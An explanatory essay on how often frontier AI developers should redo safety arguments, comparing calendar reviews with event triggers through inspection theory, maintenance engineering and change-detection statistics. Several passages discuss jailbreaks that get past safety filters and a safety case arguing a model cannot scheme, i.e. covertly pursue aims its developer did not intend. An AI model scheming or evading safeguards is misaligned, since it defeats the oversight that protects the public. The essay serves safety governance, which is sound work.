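# When to redo an AI safety argument: fixed review intervals and event triggers

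## What is a safety argument, and what can cause it to be redone?

A safety argument for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the reasoning that leads from evidence, such as test results, to the claim that the model is safe enough in a stated setting. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, make such arguments before a release, and some now want them before training continues. The argument holds only while its premises do, and these can fail as developers change their models, outsiders find ways around the safeguards, and researchers learn more about the threats. Someone therefore has to decide how often to redo the argument and which signals should require redoing it sooner.

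A safety case is the structured, written form of a safety argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers in aviation and defence use it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. An objective might be to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million. Scope is the part that matters for deciding when to redo the argument, because it specifies which version of the system the argument covers, which safeguards are in place, who has access and sometimes an expiry date (two years, in one of the paper's examples).

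Full safety cases for frontier AI are still partly an aspiration. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as a goal the company was building towards. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admitted that they could not yet produce a full and correct one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If Westover is right, scheduled reviews cannot fix the argument, because a reassessment can catch a premise that has become outdated but does much less for reasoning that was poor from the start.

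### An example with three premises

Suppose a developer has built a model that writes software and wants to sell it to businesses. The danger is cyberattack. The developer claims that the release will not lead to a serious attack, and gives three premises:

- The model lacks the dangerous skill. In tests it could not break into a well-defended network without expert help.
- The safeguards hold. A filter blocks requests for attack code, and hired testers failed to get past it.
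- Few people have access. Only some three hundred companies, whose identity the developer has checked, can use the model.

The premises back each other up. The tests don't rule out that the model might save a trained attacker some time, and the filter is meant to cover that case. If the filter occasionally fails, few people could benefit. The whole argument assumes that a serious attack takes the skill the developer tested for.

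Further training is the most obvious way for the argument to fail. If the developer trains the model for another month to make it a better programmer, the model usually also gets better at finding flaws in other people's programs. Critics have raised this problem with the safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). It reasoned that scheming requires both expert-level stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and that Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that situational awareness and many of the ingredients of stealth, such as planning, also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore building, between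 assessments, the capabilities whose absence its argument depends on.

The skill premise can also fail even if the model itself hasn't changed. A model that could not break into a network from a chat window may manage it with scaffolding, the surrounding software that can give it a command line, a memory and permission to keep trying for hours. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists scaffolding updates and new tools, along with retraining, among the changes that can invalidate old evidence. One remedy is to build a margin into the argument. A sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows in advance for a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, and for extra training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. Once the system has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

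The filter may fail in an afternoon if a user finds wording that gets past it (a jailbreak) and posts it on social media. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues use this example, in which the developer's incident team returns to the safety case written at release and checks whether the safeguards it describes are still sufficient. Safeguards can also weaken gradually, so Buhl and colleagues want a developer that has estimated how often its model refuses harmful requests to keep measuring that rate after release.

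Developers usually widen access deliberately, for example by opening the model to anyone with a free account. That should be easy to notice if someone wrote down what "limited" access meant. DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment", but the outside reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind's own staff or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

New knowledge about the threat is awkward to handle because it can weaken a safety argument when the model, the filter and the customer list haven't changed. Security researchers might discover an easily exploited flaw in a program that hospitals everywhere use, so that a serious attack now takes only modest skill. The reviewers raised this kind of objection to DeepMind's premise about stealth. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and the trading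 firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of what a scheming model could do on purpose, but they show that severe harm can get past ordinary controls. Both also happened before DeepMind wrote its case, so the premise was doubtful from the start, and monitoring for changes would not have revealed the problem.

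### The argument, the evidence and the framework

Developers redo three things on different schedules: the safety argument, the evidence that supports it, and the safety framework. The safety argument concerns particular models in a particular setting. The evidence includes the break-in tests, the attempts to get past the filter, and the access records. The safety framework is the developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models.

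Evidence goes out of date piece by piece. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register in which every item of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on. The effect of a change on an item depends on the size of the change and the strength of the dependency. If the break-in tests depend critically on the model, a person must confirm the result after a small patch, the tests must be rerun after a minor update, and the result becomes invalid after a major update. The customer list doesn't depend on the model, so model updates don't affect it. But an item with no declared dependencies must be retested after any change larger than a patch, because nobody can show that the change left it unaffected. This is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

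Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, changed from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 2026. The policy provides for separate Risk Reports that apply it to actual models. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The comparable document under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the Model Report.

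Revising a framework is therefore not evidence that anyone has rechecked a model. But many safety arguments depend on the framework because they take the form "this model is below the framework's danger threshold". If the company decides that it set the threshold in the wrong place, every argument that relied on it needs to be reviewed.

### What can force a reassessment

A calendar trigger requires reassessment after a set time, whatever has happened, while an event trigger requires it when a specified event occurs. The table lists four kinds of event trigger and shows how each applies to the software-writing model.

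| Trigger | What sets it off | In the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A set time has passed | Six months since the last full reassessment | Whatever goes wrong between dates |
| Compute or capability increment | Training computation or a test score has risen by a set amount | The model passes a break-in test it used to fail | Gains from new tools, and skills no test covers |
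| Release | The developer ships a new version or widens access | Free accounts open | Danger during training or use inside the company |
| Incident | Something goes wrong, or nearly does | A jailbreak appears online | Failures nobody detects or reports |
| Official's discretion | A person with the authority asks for it | A director wants a fresh look at the filter | Whatever that person has not heard about |

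Triggers based on compute normally use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and is a rough measure of how far a model has advanced. OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *openai preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Much of the early writing on AI safety cases assumed that release was the natural time to make the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise that literature for arguing only at deployment, whereas safety engineers expect a case to run from the start of development until the system's retirement. Developments since then have strengthened their criticism. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and OpenAI wants structured safety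 documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. In the example, the developer's own engineers may have used the model for months before any customer does.

Two triggers can also occur together. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's framework. The first is an incident trigger and the second is a capability trigger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting the framework.

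Discretionary requests for review get less attention than the other triggers. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in the company's governance, to request an outside review of a Risk Report even if no threshold has been crossed. This helps with concerns that the written rules don't cover, though it helps little if the trustees are badly informed.

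Most serious proposals combine the two kinds of trigger. Under a hybrid schedule, reassessment is due after an event or at a time limit, whichever comes first. Srivastava applies this rule to each piece of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, instead divides the work by how fast the things being examined change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year and review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, while automated systems would continuously monitor the model's day-to-day behaviour. A developer could combine the two approaches by putting a time limit on each part of the audit.

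### Light checks, full reassessments and exposure time

A full reassessment redoes the whole argument, covering risks, evidence, safeguards and conclusion. A light check takes less work, is often automated, and is used to determine whether a full reassessment is needed. The developer in the example might run two hundred break-in exercises every night and compare the scores with those of the baseline, the version of the system that last had a full reassessment. If it compared them with last week's version instead, it could miss a long series of small gains. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly distinguished between preliminary and comprehensive assessments.

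According to outside reviewers' description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google sets an alert threshold for each dangerous capability level and tests its models at regular intervals. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the dangerous level. This assumption is sensible if the margin between the threshold and the dangerous level is wide and progress is smooth, but it fails if a capability jumps between rounds.

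Exposure time is the time during which a premise of the argument is false and no reassessment has found the problem. Suppose the developer redoes the whole argument every 1 January and 1 July, and a routine update opens a hole in the filter on 1 March. If nobody notices before the 1 July review, exposure lasts four months. If a user posts the jailbreak on 15 March and the resulting reassessment confirms the problem on 29 March, exposure lasts four weeks, and for the first two of those there was no incident to trigger a reassessment. Exposure may not lead to harm, since the other two premises may still be true, but people are relying on the argument without knowing that one of its layers has failed.

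Shortening the interval reduces exposure but takes more effort. The outside review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, with little access to the company. DeepMind had limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months. At one review every four months, the work would occupy one person full-time for a single developer's argument about a single kind of risk. Repeat reviews would presumably go faster, but a full reassessment also includes new tests, which a review of a published document does not.

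Hurried reassessments can become superficial. Safety engineers use "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, and Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could go the same way. A team with a deadline every few weeks will be tempted to change the date and the version number and leave the reasoning alone. Such a reassessment meets the deadline but finds nothing. Engineers who maintain machinery have a formula for balancing the cost of inspections against the cost of undetected faults, but it is based on the assumption that an inspection finds the fault.

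Event triggers prompt a review only when there is a reason for one, but they depend on somebody detecting the event and agreeing that it is large enough to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how much a model's capabilities must change before it should lose its certificate. Some failures also give no signal, such as a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps private, a skill that no test covers, or a premise that was wrong from the beginning. The reviewers of DeepMind's case complained that its four-month limit was not tied to any measurable criteria, and warned that without a defined way of keeping it valid, even a well-built safety case "degrades silently". A fixed date is the only trigger that doesn't depend on someone noticing something, but it takes no account of how fast the model is changing.

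## How do engineers choose a fixed inspection interval?

A system needs an inspection schedule if it can fail without anyone noticing. *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) contrasts a light bulb, whose failure is obvious to everyone in the room, with a safety valve, which can look the same after it fails and stays useless until someone tests it. A false premise in a safety argument is often as hard to notice as a failed valve. For example, a filter with a hole in it still blocks most requests, so the developer keeps relying on it.

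In the classical inspection problem, a system fails at an unknown time and nobody finds out until the next inspection. Each inspection costs money, and so does the time between the failure and its discovery. Barlow and Hunter set out this cost model in 1960, and in 1963 they and Proschan worked out the best schedules for it. Munford lists the model's assumptions: an inspection takes no time, does no damage and always reveals the true state, and a failed system stays failed until somebody repairs it.

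### The square-root rule

Let c be the cost of one review, h the harm done by a year of exposure, and L the number of faults that arise per year. A developer that reviews every T years carries out 1/T reviews a year and pays c/T for them. A fault can arise at any point between two reviews, so on average it waits half an interval, T/2, for someone to find it. L faults a year therefore produce LT/2 years of exposure, which cost hLT/2. Adding the two gives

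yearly cost ≈ c/T + hLT/2

Longer intervals shrink the first term and swell the second. The cost is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + hL/2, is zero, so the best interval is

T = √(2c/(hL))

At that interval, the developer spends as much on reviews as it loses to faults it hasn't found yet.

Suppose a review costs $2 million and a year of exposure does $64 million of harm (c = 2, h = 64). If a fault arises once every four years, L is 0.25 and the best interval is √(4/16), or six months. Reviews and exposure then cost $4 million a year each. If faults arise once a year, L is 1, the best interval is √(4/64), or three months, and each cost rises to $8 million a year. So when the fault rate quadruples, the best interval halves and the total yearly cost doubles. The best interval also varies with the square root of the price of a review, so if automation cut that price to a hundredth, the interval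 would fall to a tenth.

The harm figure, h, already accounts for how likely an emergency is. Munford's example is fire-fighting equipment, which can be broken for months without causing harm if there is no fire. So h is the damage from one emergency multiplied by the number of emergencies expected per year. Munford also considers a factory that cannot tell when a machine developed a fault and must rework everything made since the last good inspection. Each fault then means reworking a whole interval's output instead of half on average, and the six-month interval in the example drops to 4.2 months. A developer that finds a hole in its filter and must search its logs back to the last clean review is in much the same position.

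The rule works only when LT, the expected number of faults per interval, is small. The values in the two cases above, 1/8 and 1/4, are small enough. For L = 1, the exact equations in the textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* give a best interval of 2.9 months for the lowest cost up to the discovery of the first fault, or 3.3 months for the lowest long-run yearly cost with free and immediate repairs. At LT = 2 the approximation is useless, because it implies that the premise is false all the time when the true figure is about 57%.

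In the long-run version, more frequent faults call for shorter intervals only up to a point. With the example's costs, the best interval is shortest, at about five and a half weeks, when faults arise about seventeen times a year. Beyond that rate it lengthens, and above thirty-two faults a year no review is worth its price, because $2 million then buys less than twelve days, on average, before the next fault. A developer whose premises failed that often would need a more robust argument or cheaper reviews.

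### When faults become likelier over time

A constant fault rate suits accidents, which are as likely to damage a new valve as an old one, but not wear. If the rate rises with age, more faults build up in each successive equal interval, and Barlow, Hunter and Proschan proved that for a broad class of such cases the best intervals keep getting shorter. The textbook chapter gives the example of a unit whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age. The first check comes after 206 units of time, the second 102 later and the third 85 after that, and by the fourteenth the gap is down to 47.

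The engineer finds that schedule by trial and error, guessing the first date, calculating the later ones from it, and adjusting the guess if the intervals start to grow or turn negative. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) gives a shortcut for frequent checks that amounts to using the square-root rule with the current fault rate in place of L. If the fault rate in the example started at 0.25 a year and doubled every year, the interval would shrink from six months to about four months after one year, three months after two years, and six weeks after four years.

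The shortcuts cost only slightly more than the exact optimum. Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared several in *Inspection policies* and found that their own refinement of Keller's method added less than half a percent to the cost. Another shortcut, from Munford, is to schedule the next inspection for when the chance of a new fault since the last inspection reaches a fixed level, such as one in five. This may suit a safety team better, since people can argue about a probability more easily than about a recursive formula.

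An AI model does not wear out, but its fault rate could still rise if the developer ships updates faster or attackers get better tools. The rate could also fall once testers have found the easy jailbreaks, in which case the same rule makes the intervals longer.

### When reviews miss the fault

Suppose each review has a probability b of missing a fault that is there. The fault waits half an interval for its first review, then with probability b it waits a whole interval more, with probability b² yet another, and so on. The average exposure comes to

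(T/2) × (1 + b)/(1 − b)

and the best interval shrinks by a factor of √((1 − b)/(1 + b)). If reviews miss half of the faults, average exposure at a given interval triples, and the six-month interval becomes three and a half months. Kaio and Osaki also allow for false alarms, and for a constant fault rate they find that the first interval should be longer than all the later ones. The system certainly works on day one, whereas after a clean result from a fallible inspection it may already have failed.

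All of this depends on each review having an independent chance of finding the fault. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether staff still understand the research AI does for them, makes the same assumption. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit and the failures are independent, seventeen random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If the auditors all ask the same inadequate question, the audits after the first add nothing.

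This difference determines whether the developer should review more or less often. Take the six-month example again and suppose that half of all faults are of a kind the review method cannot detect, however often the developer repeats it. Those faults do their harm whatever the interval, so if the harms simply add up, only the other half should count towards L. The best interval then lengthens to eight and a half months, whereas it would shorten if reviews missed half the faults at random. Finding the faults this method cannot detect requires a different kind of review. The stealth premise in Google DeepMind's safety case is an example of a fault that repeating the same tests would not find.

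Reviews also take time, contrary to the classical assumption. The outside review of DeepMind's case took three months. If reviewers work from evidence collected on the first day, faults go undetected for an average of half the review interval plus those three months. Under a six-month schedule, this doubles the average exposure from three months to six. Reducing the extra three months requires faster reviews, not more frequent ones. Repairing a fault then takes more time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives its hypothetical developer a one-month grace period to respond when continuous tests show that a safeguard has weakened.

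### Does the rule carry over to AI?

Nobody appears to have published a reassessment interval for an AI safety argument calculated this way. The nearest attempt, *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), concerns product quality. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video, using human scores for 2,611 interviews recorded between March and August 2026. They derived the same square-root rule, with the drift in the agent's reliability in place of the fault rate. They did not calculate a best interval because they could not observe the cost of a round of scoring or the loss from an unreliable agent.

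Engineers could estimate how long a score stays informative. After about five weeks without a new score, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it had around its largest update. The statistical range for that five-week estimate was one to twenty-one weeks, which is wide for a system with half a year of data. Much of the drift came in a single jump in late May that matched no release in the firm's records.

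Researchers have applied the same idea to smaller decisions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) draws on inspection models to decide when a person should check an AI agent in the middle of a task. In a test with 48 people, its schedule cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end. The calculation works there because checks and undetected mistakes both take up time, which anyone can measure. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) similarly weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of a model's mistakes.

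*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) comes closer to safety, with a rule that an agent's certified robustness decays exponentially from the date of its last certification. The paper describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, but exponential decay is fastest at the start. It also assumes the shape of the curve rather than measuring it.

For a frontier model, L and h are both close to guesswork. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a successful attack would cost ten million dollars or ten billion, whether a year of exposure carries a one-in-ten or one-in-a-thousand chance of one, or whether its premises fail once a year or ten times. The product hL could then vary by a factor of a million. If the developer picks the middle of that range and gets an interval of six months, the best interval could be anywhere from six days to nearly sixteen years.

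Smaller errors add little to the total cost. In the first example, a developer that reviewed every three months or every twelve, instead of every six, would pay only 25% more than the minimum. According to the textbook chapter, the rule has the same form as the economic order quantity, a formula for how much stock to order at a time. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* shows that the penalty in that formula grows only as the fourth root of the uncertainty in the inputs. If the developer knew hL to within a range of a hundred to one and chose the middle, it would pay at worst about 74% more than the minimum. With a range of a million to one, it could pay sixteen times the minimum. A developer can therefore still use the square-root relation to estimate roughly how far to move an interval when something changes, such as the price of a review, even if the relation can't supply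 the starting interval.

Some schedules need no fault rate. Munford describes Derman's 1961 schedule for a system that is certain to fail before a known date. It minimises the largest expected cost that any pattern of failures could produce. It still requires c and h, and h is harder to justify.

Average cost is harder to justify as a target when the harm could be catastrophic. It is sensible for a company with ten thousand valves, because over the years its actual losses will come close to the average. A developer has only a handful of models, and after a large enough disaster there would be no later years to offset the loss. Nakagawa (1980) treats a somewhat similar case, a standby generator that must work when the power fails. One way to schedule its checks is to set a maximum probability that the generator is already broken when the power fails, then choose the longest interval that stays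 under it.

When LT is small and repairs are quick, a premise is false for about LT/2 of the time, so capping that fraction at ε gives an interval of 2ε/L. With a cap of 1%, one fault a year means a review every week, and one fault every four years means a review every month. The interval now varies inversely with the fault rate, not with its square root, so a fourfold fault rate cuts the interval to a quarter. The formula also no longer needs a harm figure, although somebody has to choose ε. At $2 million each, weekly reviews would cost about $100 million a year, so a developer that wanted a cap this tight would have to rely mostly on light checks.

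Faults may also affect several models at once. If ten models sit behind the same filter, a jailbreak that gets past it exposes all ten. The average harm is the same as with ten separate filters that fail equally often, but the average doesn't show that the harm happens all at once. A single review of the shared filter protects all ten models, so h is ten times larger for the same c, which shortens a six-month interval to just under two months.

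Evidence on shared faults in AI is thin. Zhang and Esposito suspected that the company supplying their agent's underlying model might have changed it without renaming it, which could affect every customer, but they could not separate this from other explanations. They also found that two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Because both reviewers had scored the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could correct for a stable difference between them. But if both had become more lenient together, the scores would have looked the same as if the agent had improved.

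Published guidance for AI indicates when monitoring should be more frequent but doesn't give a specific interval. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring higher-risk systems more often, to keep the average time to detection as short as possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down a developer that says it may test more often if its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, because the developer doesn't explain what the buffer is or what determines how often it tests. A developer could answer that criticism, without claiming to know the best interval, by publishing the values of c, h and L behind its interval, or L and the cap. Outsiders could then see which guess the schedule depends on most.

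## When does acting on signals beat a fixed interval?

The square-root rule sets the next review date without using any information about what happens before then. Engineers who practise condition-based maintenance instead watch for signs of trouble, such as vibration in a bearing or metal particles in the oil, and act when they find them. Much of the case for this approach came from airlines, which found that a lot of their scheduled overhauls achieved little.

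*Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, found that most of the types of United Airlines components it studied had no age beyond which failure became markedly more likely. According to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, 89% of the types had no such "wear-out zone", so replacing those parts at a set age would not have helped. The other 11% did wear out, including the 4% that followed the "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate is high early on, low in mid-life and high again late. WBDG, an online guide to building design, quotes the conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the limit. These findings overturned the airlines' belief that more frequent overhauls protected equipment better and that the only problem was finding the right age limit.

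The 89% figure counts types of component, though people often repeat it as a share of failures. A few types that wear out could still cause many of the breakdowns. The figure also describes aircraft, and Reliamag's *Rethinking Maintenance* warns against applying it to crushers and slurry pumps. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports a similar result for submarines, where most of the components that Navy analysts examined showed no link between age and reliability. The analysts counted a component as wearing out only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least a tenth of the variation. The second condition could miss real wear in noisy data, so the true share of components with no link may be somewhat smaller.

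These findings are evidence against overhauling equipment because of its age, but not against inspecting it on a schedule. The square-root rule already assumes that failures can happen at any age, and two of Nowlan and Heap's four types of maintenance task are inspections, one for signs of a coming failure and one for failures that have already happened unnoticed. A developer that rewrites sound reasoning because it is a year old is like an airline that overhauls a healthy engine. Checking whether the premises still hold is an inspection, and the airline data give no reason to stop doing it.

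### How long a warning lasts

Maintenance engineers decide how often to check equipment using the P-F interval, the time between the first detectable symptom ("potential failure") and the failure itself ("functional failure"). Maintenance World, a trade publication, suggests setting the time between checks to half the P-F interval, and adds that the mean time between failures doesn't matter for this purpose. A bearing that fails once in twenty years but gives only a week's warning therefore needs a check every few days.

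Checking once per P-F interval guarantees a check within the warning period, but it may fall on the last day. Checking twice as often leaves at least half the warning period to act in, or a second chance if the first check misses the symptom. The *P-F Interval Calculator* from Sensemore, which sells monitoring equipment, also allows for response time. It subtracts the time needed to respond from the P-F interval, then divides the remainder by the number of checks wanted.

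In AI, the nearest thing to a P-F interval is the time a model takes to go from an alert threshold to the dangerous level. Suppose the software-writing model's break-in scores would take five months to rise that far, and a full reassessment takes three. That leaves two months to notice the rise, so to have two chances to notice it, the developer needs a light check every (5 − 3)/2 months, or once a month. If the rise took less than three months, even constant checking wouldn't leave enough time, and the developer would have to lower the alert threshold or reassess faster.

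Published P-F intervals are averages, so the half-interval rule can still miss warnings that are shorter than the gap between checks. If warnings lasted eight weeks on average but varied widely (following an exponential distribution), checks every four weeks would miss about a fifth of them. Some faults, such as a new jailbreak, give no warning, so a check can find them only after they have happened.

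### Acting when the error passes a limit

In control engineering, an event-triggered controller corrects a system only when its error passes a limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated how much this improves on correcting at regular intervals. In their simplest model, the error drifts at random, as if a coin toss decided each tiny step up or down, and each correction resets it to zero.

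In suitable units, the variance of the error (its average squared size) is t at time t after a correction, so a controller that corrects every h units of time has an average variance of h/2. An event-triggered controller corrects when the error reaches +d or −d. This takes d² units of time on average, and the variance averages d²/6 over the whole cycle. If d² equals h, both controllers make the same number of corrections in the long run, but the event-triggered one has a third of the variance (h/6 rather than h/2). It can also match the periodic controller's variance with a third of the corrections. It does better because the periodic controller corrects errors that are still tiny and leaves large ones until the next scheduled correction.

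Åström and Bernhardsson also give a ratio of 4.7, but the comparison is with a conventional controller that spreads each correction over the interval, so part of the advantage comes from the kind of correction. A later paper, *On minimum-variance event-triggered control*, proves that their rule is optimal for this one-dimensional system and extends the result to noisy measurements.

The threefold gain depends on generous assumptions: the controller measures the error continuously, the error never jumps, and a correction instantly removes the whole error. Continuous measurement is the easiest of these to relax. Åström and Bernhardsson found that frequent sampling works nearly as well, provided samples are much more frequent than corrections. For a safety argument, that corresponds to a light check every night and an occasional full reassessment, so even an event-triggered scheme includes frequent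 checks at a fixed interval.

The gain also shrinks when the error can drift in several directions. With n equally important directions and one limit on the overall distance, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1 + 2/n, which is 3 for one direction and 1.2 for ten. A safety argument has many premises that can fail separately, so a developer that combines them into one overall score should expect much less than a threefold gain.

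The basic scheme allows one correction to follow another almost immediately. Henningsson and Cervin (2006), in *Event-Based Control over Networks*, note that no network could guarantee capacity for such a controller, and *Sporadic control of first-order linear stochastic systems* also treats a minimum gap between events as necessary in any real implementation. Henningsson and Cervin set the minimum gap equal to the periodic controller's interval. The event-triggered controller then had about 20% less variance, with corrections about 60% further apart on average. When they held the variance equal instead, corrections came 180% further apart. These gains are clear but smaller than the original result suggests.

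A safety team needs a minimum gap too, because it can't begin a new three-month reassessment every time a score changes slightly. Two of Henningsson and Cervin's observations also apply here. If the error drifts much faster than the designer expected, it is nearly always past the limit by the time the minimum gap ends, so the event-triggered controller becomes a periodic one. A developer whose models change very quickly would likewise end up reassessing at fixed intervals, even with event triggers. And an unexpected delay between sensor and controller can leave a system in a state where it generates no further events and looks, from outside, just like a system with nothing wrong.

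### How fast a noisy test can raise the alarm

Real light checks are noisy. Suppose the developer runs its 200 break-in exercises every night and the baseline model passes 20 on average. Chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about four, so a night with 25 passes is only weak evidence that anything has changed.

The simplest alarm, the Shewhart chart, goes off when one reading crosses a limit, and it ignores all earlier readings. The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit. For each reading x, the tester compares f₁(x), the probability of that reading if the model has changed, with f₀(x), its probability if the model has not. The running total W then follows the rule

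Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)))

Each reading raises the total if it is evidence of a change and lowers it, though never below zero, if it is evidence against one. For a rise of one standard deviation with normally distributed noise, each reading adds its height above the baseline, in standard deviations, minus 0.5. Readings of 1.4, 0.3 and 1.8 on three nights would add 0.9, −0.2 and 1.3, for a total of 2.0, although none is alarming alone.

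A higher limit means fewer false alarms and slower detection. In one simulated run in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the average reading rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after reading 500, far too little to see on a graph. With a limit of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 readings later. A limit of 1 would have detected it sooner but raised a false alarm at reading 112.

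Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the general form of this tradeoff. To keep false alarms at least γ checks apart on average, it is enough to set the limit at ln γ. After a real change, each check adds I to the total on average, where I is the information per check, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The delay is therefore roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / I

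A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats of evidence per check. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the limit is ln 1,000, or 6.9, and detection takes 6.9/0.5, or about 14 checks, which is about two weeks of nightly tests.

Exact calculations give slightly better results. JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes figures for charts that watch for shifts in both directions. On average, CUSUM takes 10.4 checks to catch a shift of one standard deviation and gives a false alarm every 465 checks. A Shewhart chart takes 44 checks to catch the same shift and gives more false alarms, one every 370 checks.

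The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms rarer adds little time. Going from one false alarm per 1,000 checks to one per 10,000 lengthens the delay from 14 checks to 18. Weak signals lengthen it far more, because information falls with the square of the shift. A shift half as large gives a quarter of the information and takes about 55 checks to detect. In the example, a rise from 20 passes to about 24 takes two weeks to confirm, and a rise to 22 takes nearly eight weeks.

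Better statistics can't remove this delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Lorden's 1971 result that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that measure. The developer can get a faster alarm only by accepting more false ones or by collecting more information. Running eight hundred exercises a night instead of two hundred would cut the delay from two weeks to three or four nights, at four times the nightly cost.

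Those proofs assume independent readings and a tester who knows what the scores will look like after the change. The average delay may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the test, due to Poor, for cases where harm multiplies at each check until the change is detected, as in a cascading power failure. This version adds a small constant to the total at each check, so it raises an alarm more readily. No version helps if a premise fails in a way the exercises don't measure, because I is then zero and the formula gives an infinite delay.

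### Combining signals with a clock

Suppose signals catch a share p of all faults at once, and only a scheduled review can find the others. Hidden faults then arise at a rate of (1 − p)L a year instead of L. Putting that rate into the square-root rule gives

T = √(2c/(h(1 − p)L))

which is the old interval multiplied by 1/√(1 − p). At p = 0.75 the interval doubles. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a review costs $2 million, a year of exposure does $64 million of harm, and a fault arises once every four years.

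| Share of faults that signals catch | Best interval | Yearly cost of scheduled reviews and hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | $8 million |
| 50% | 8.5 months | $5.7 million |
| 75% | 12 months | $4 million |
| 90% | 19 months | $2.5 million |
| 99% | 5 years | $0.8 million |

Acting on signals adds costs. In the 75% row, with a nightly CUSUM test set to one false alarm per 1,000 checks and a full review after every alarm, false alarms cost about $0.7 million a year and real ones about $0.4 million. The two-week detection delay adds roughly $0.5 million of harm. The total is about $5.6 million, excluding the nightly tests themselves, compared with $8 million for scheduled reviews alone. None of these extra costs depends on T, so the best interval is still twelve months. The total slightly overstates the cost, because a full review after a false alarm also looks for hidden faults,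 and the next scheduled review can be timed from it.

With more tests, false alarms can cancel the whole gain. If the developer needs ten separate nightly tests to reach 75%, each with one false alarm per 1,000 checks, it gets between three and four false alarms a year. These cost over $7 million, which makes the hybrid more expensive than the calendar alone. Raising each test's limit so that it gives one false alarm per 10,000 checks brings the hybrid's total cost back to about $5.7 million but adds four nights of delay. A cheap second look before each full review would also help.

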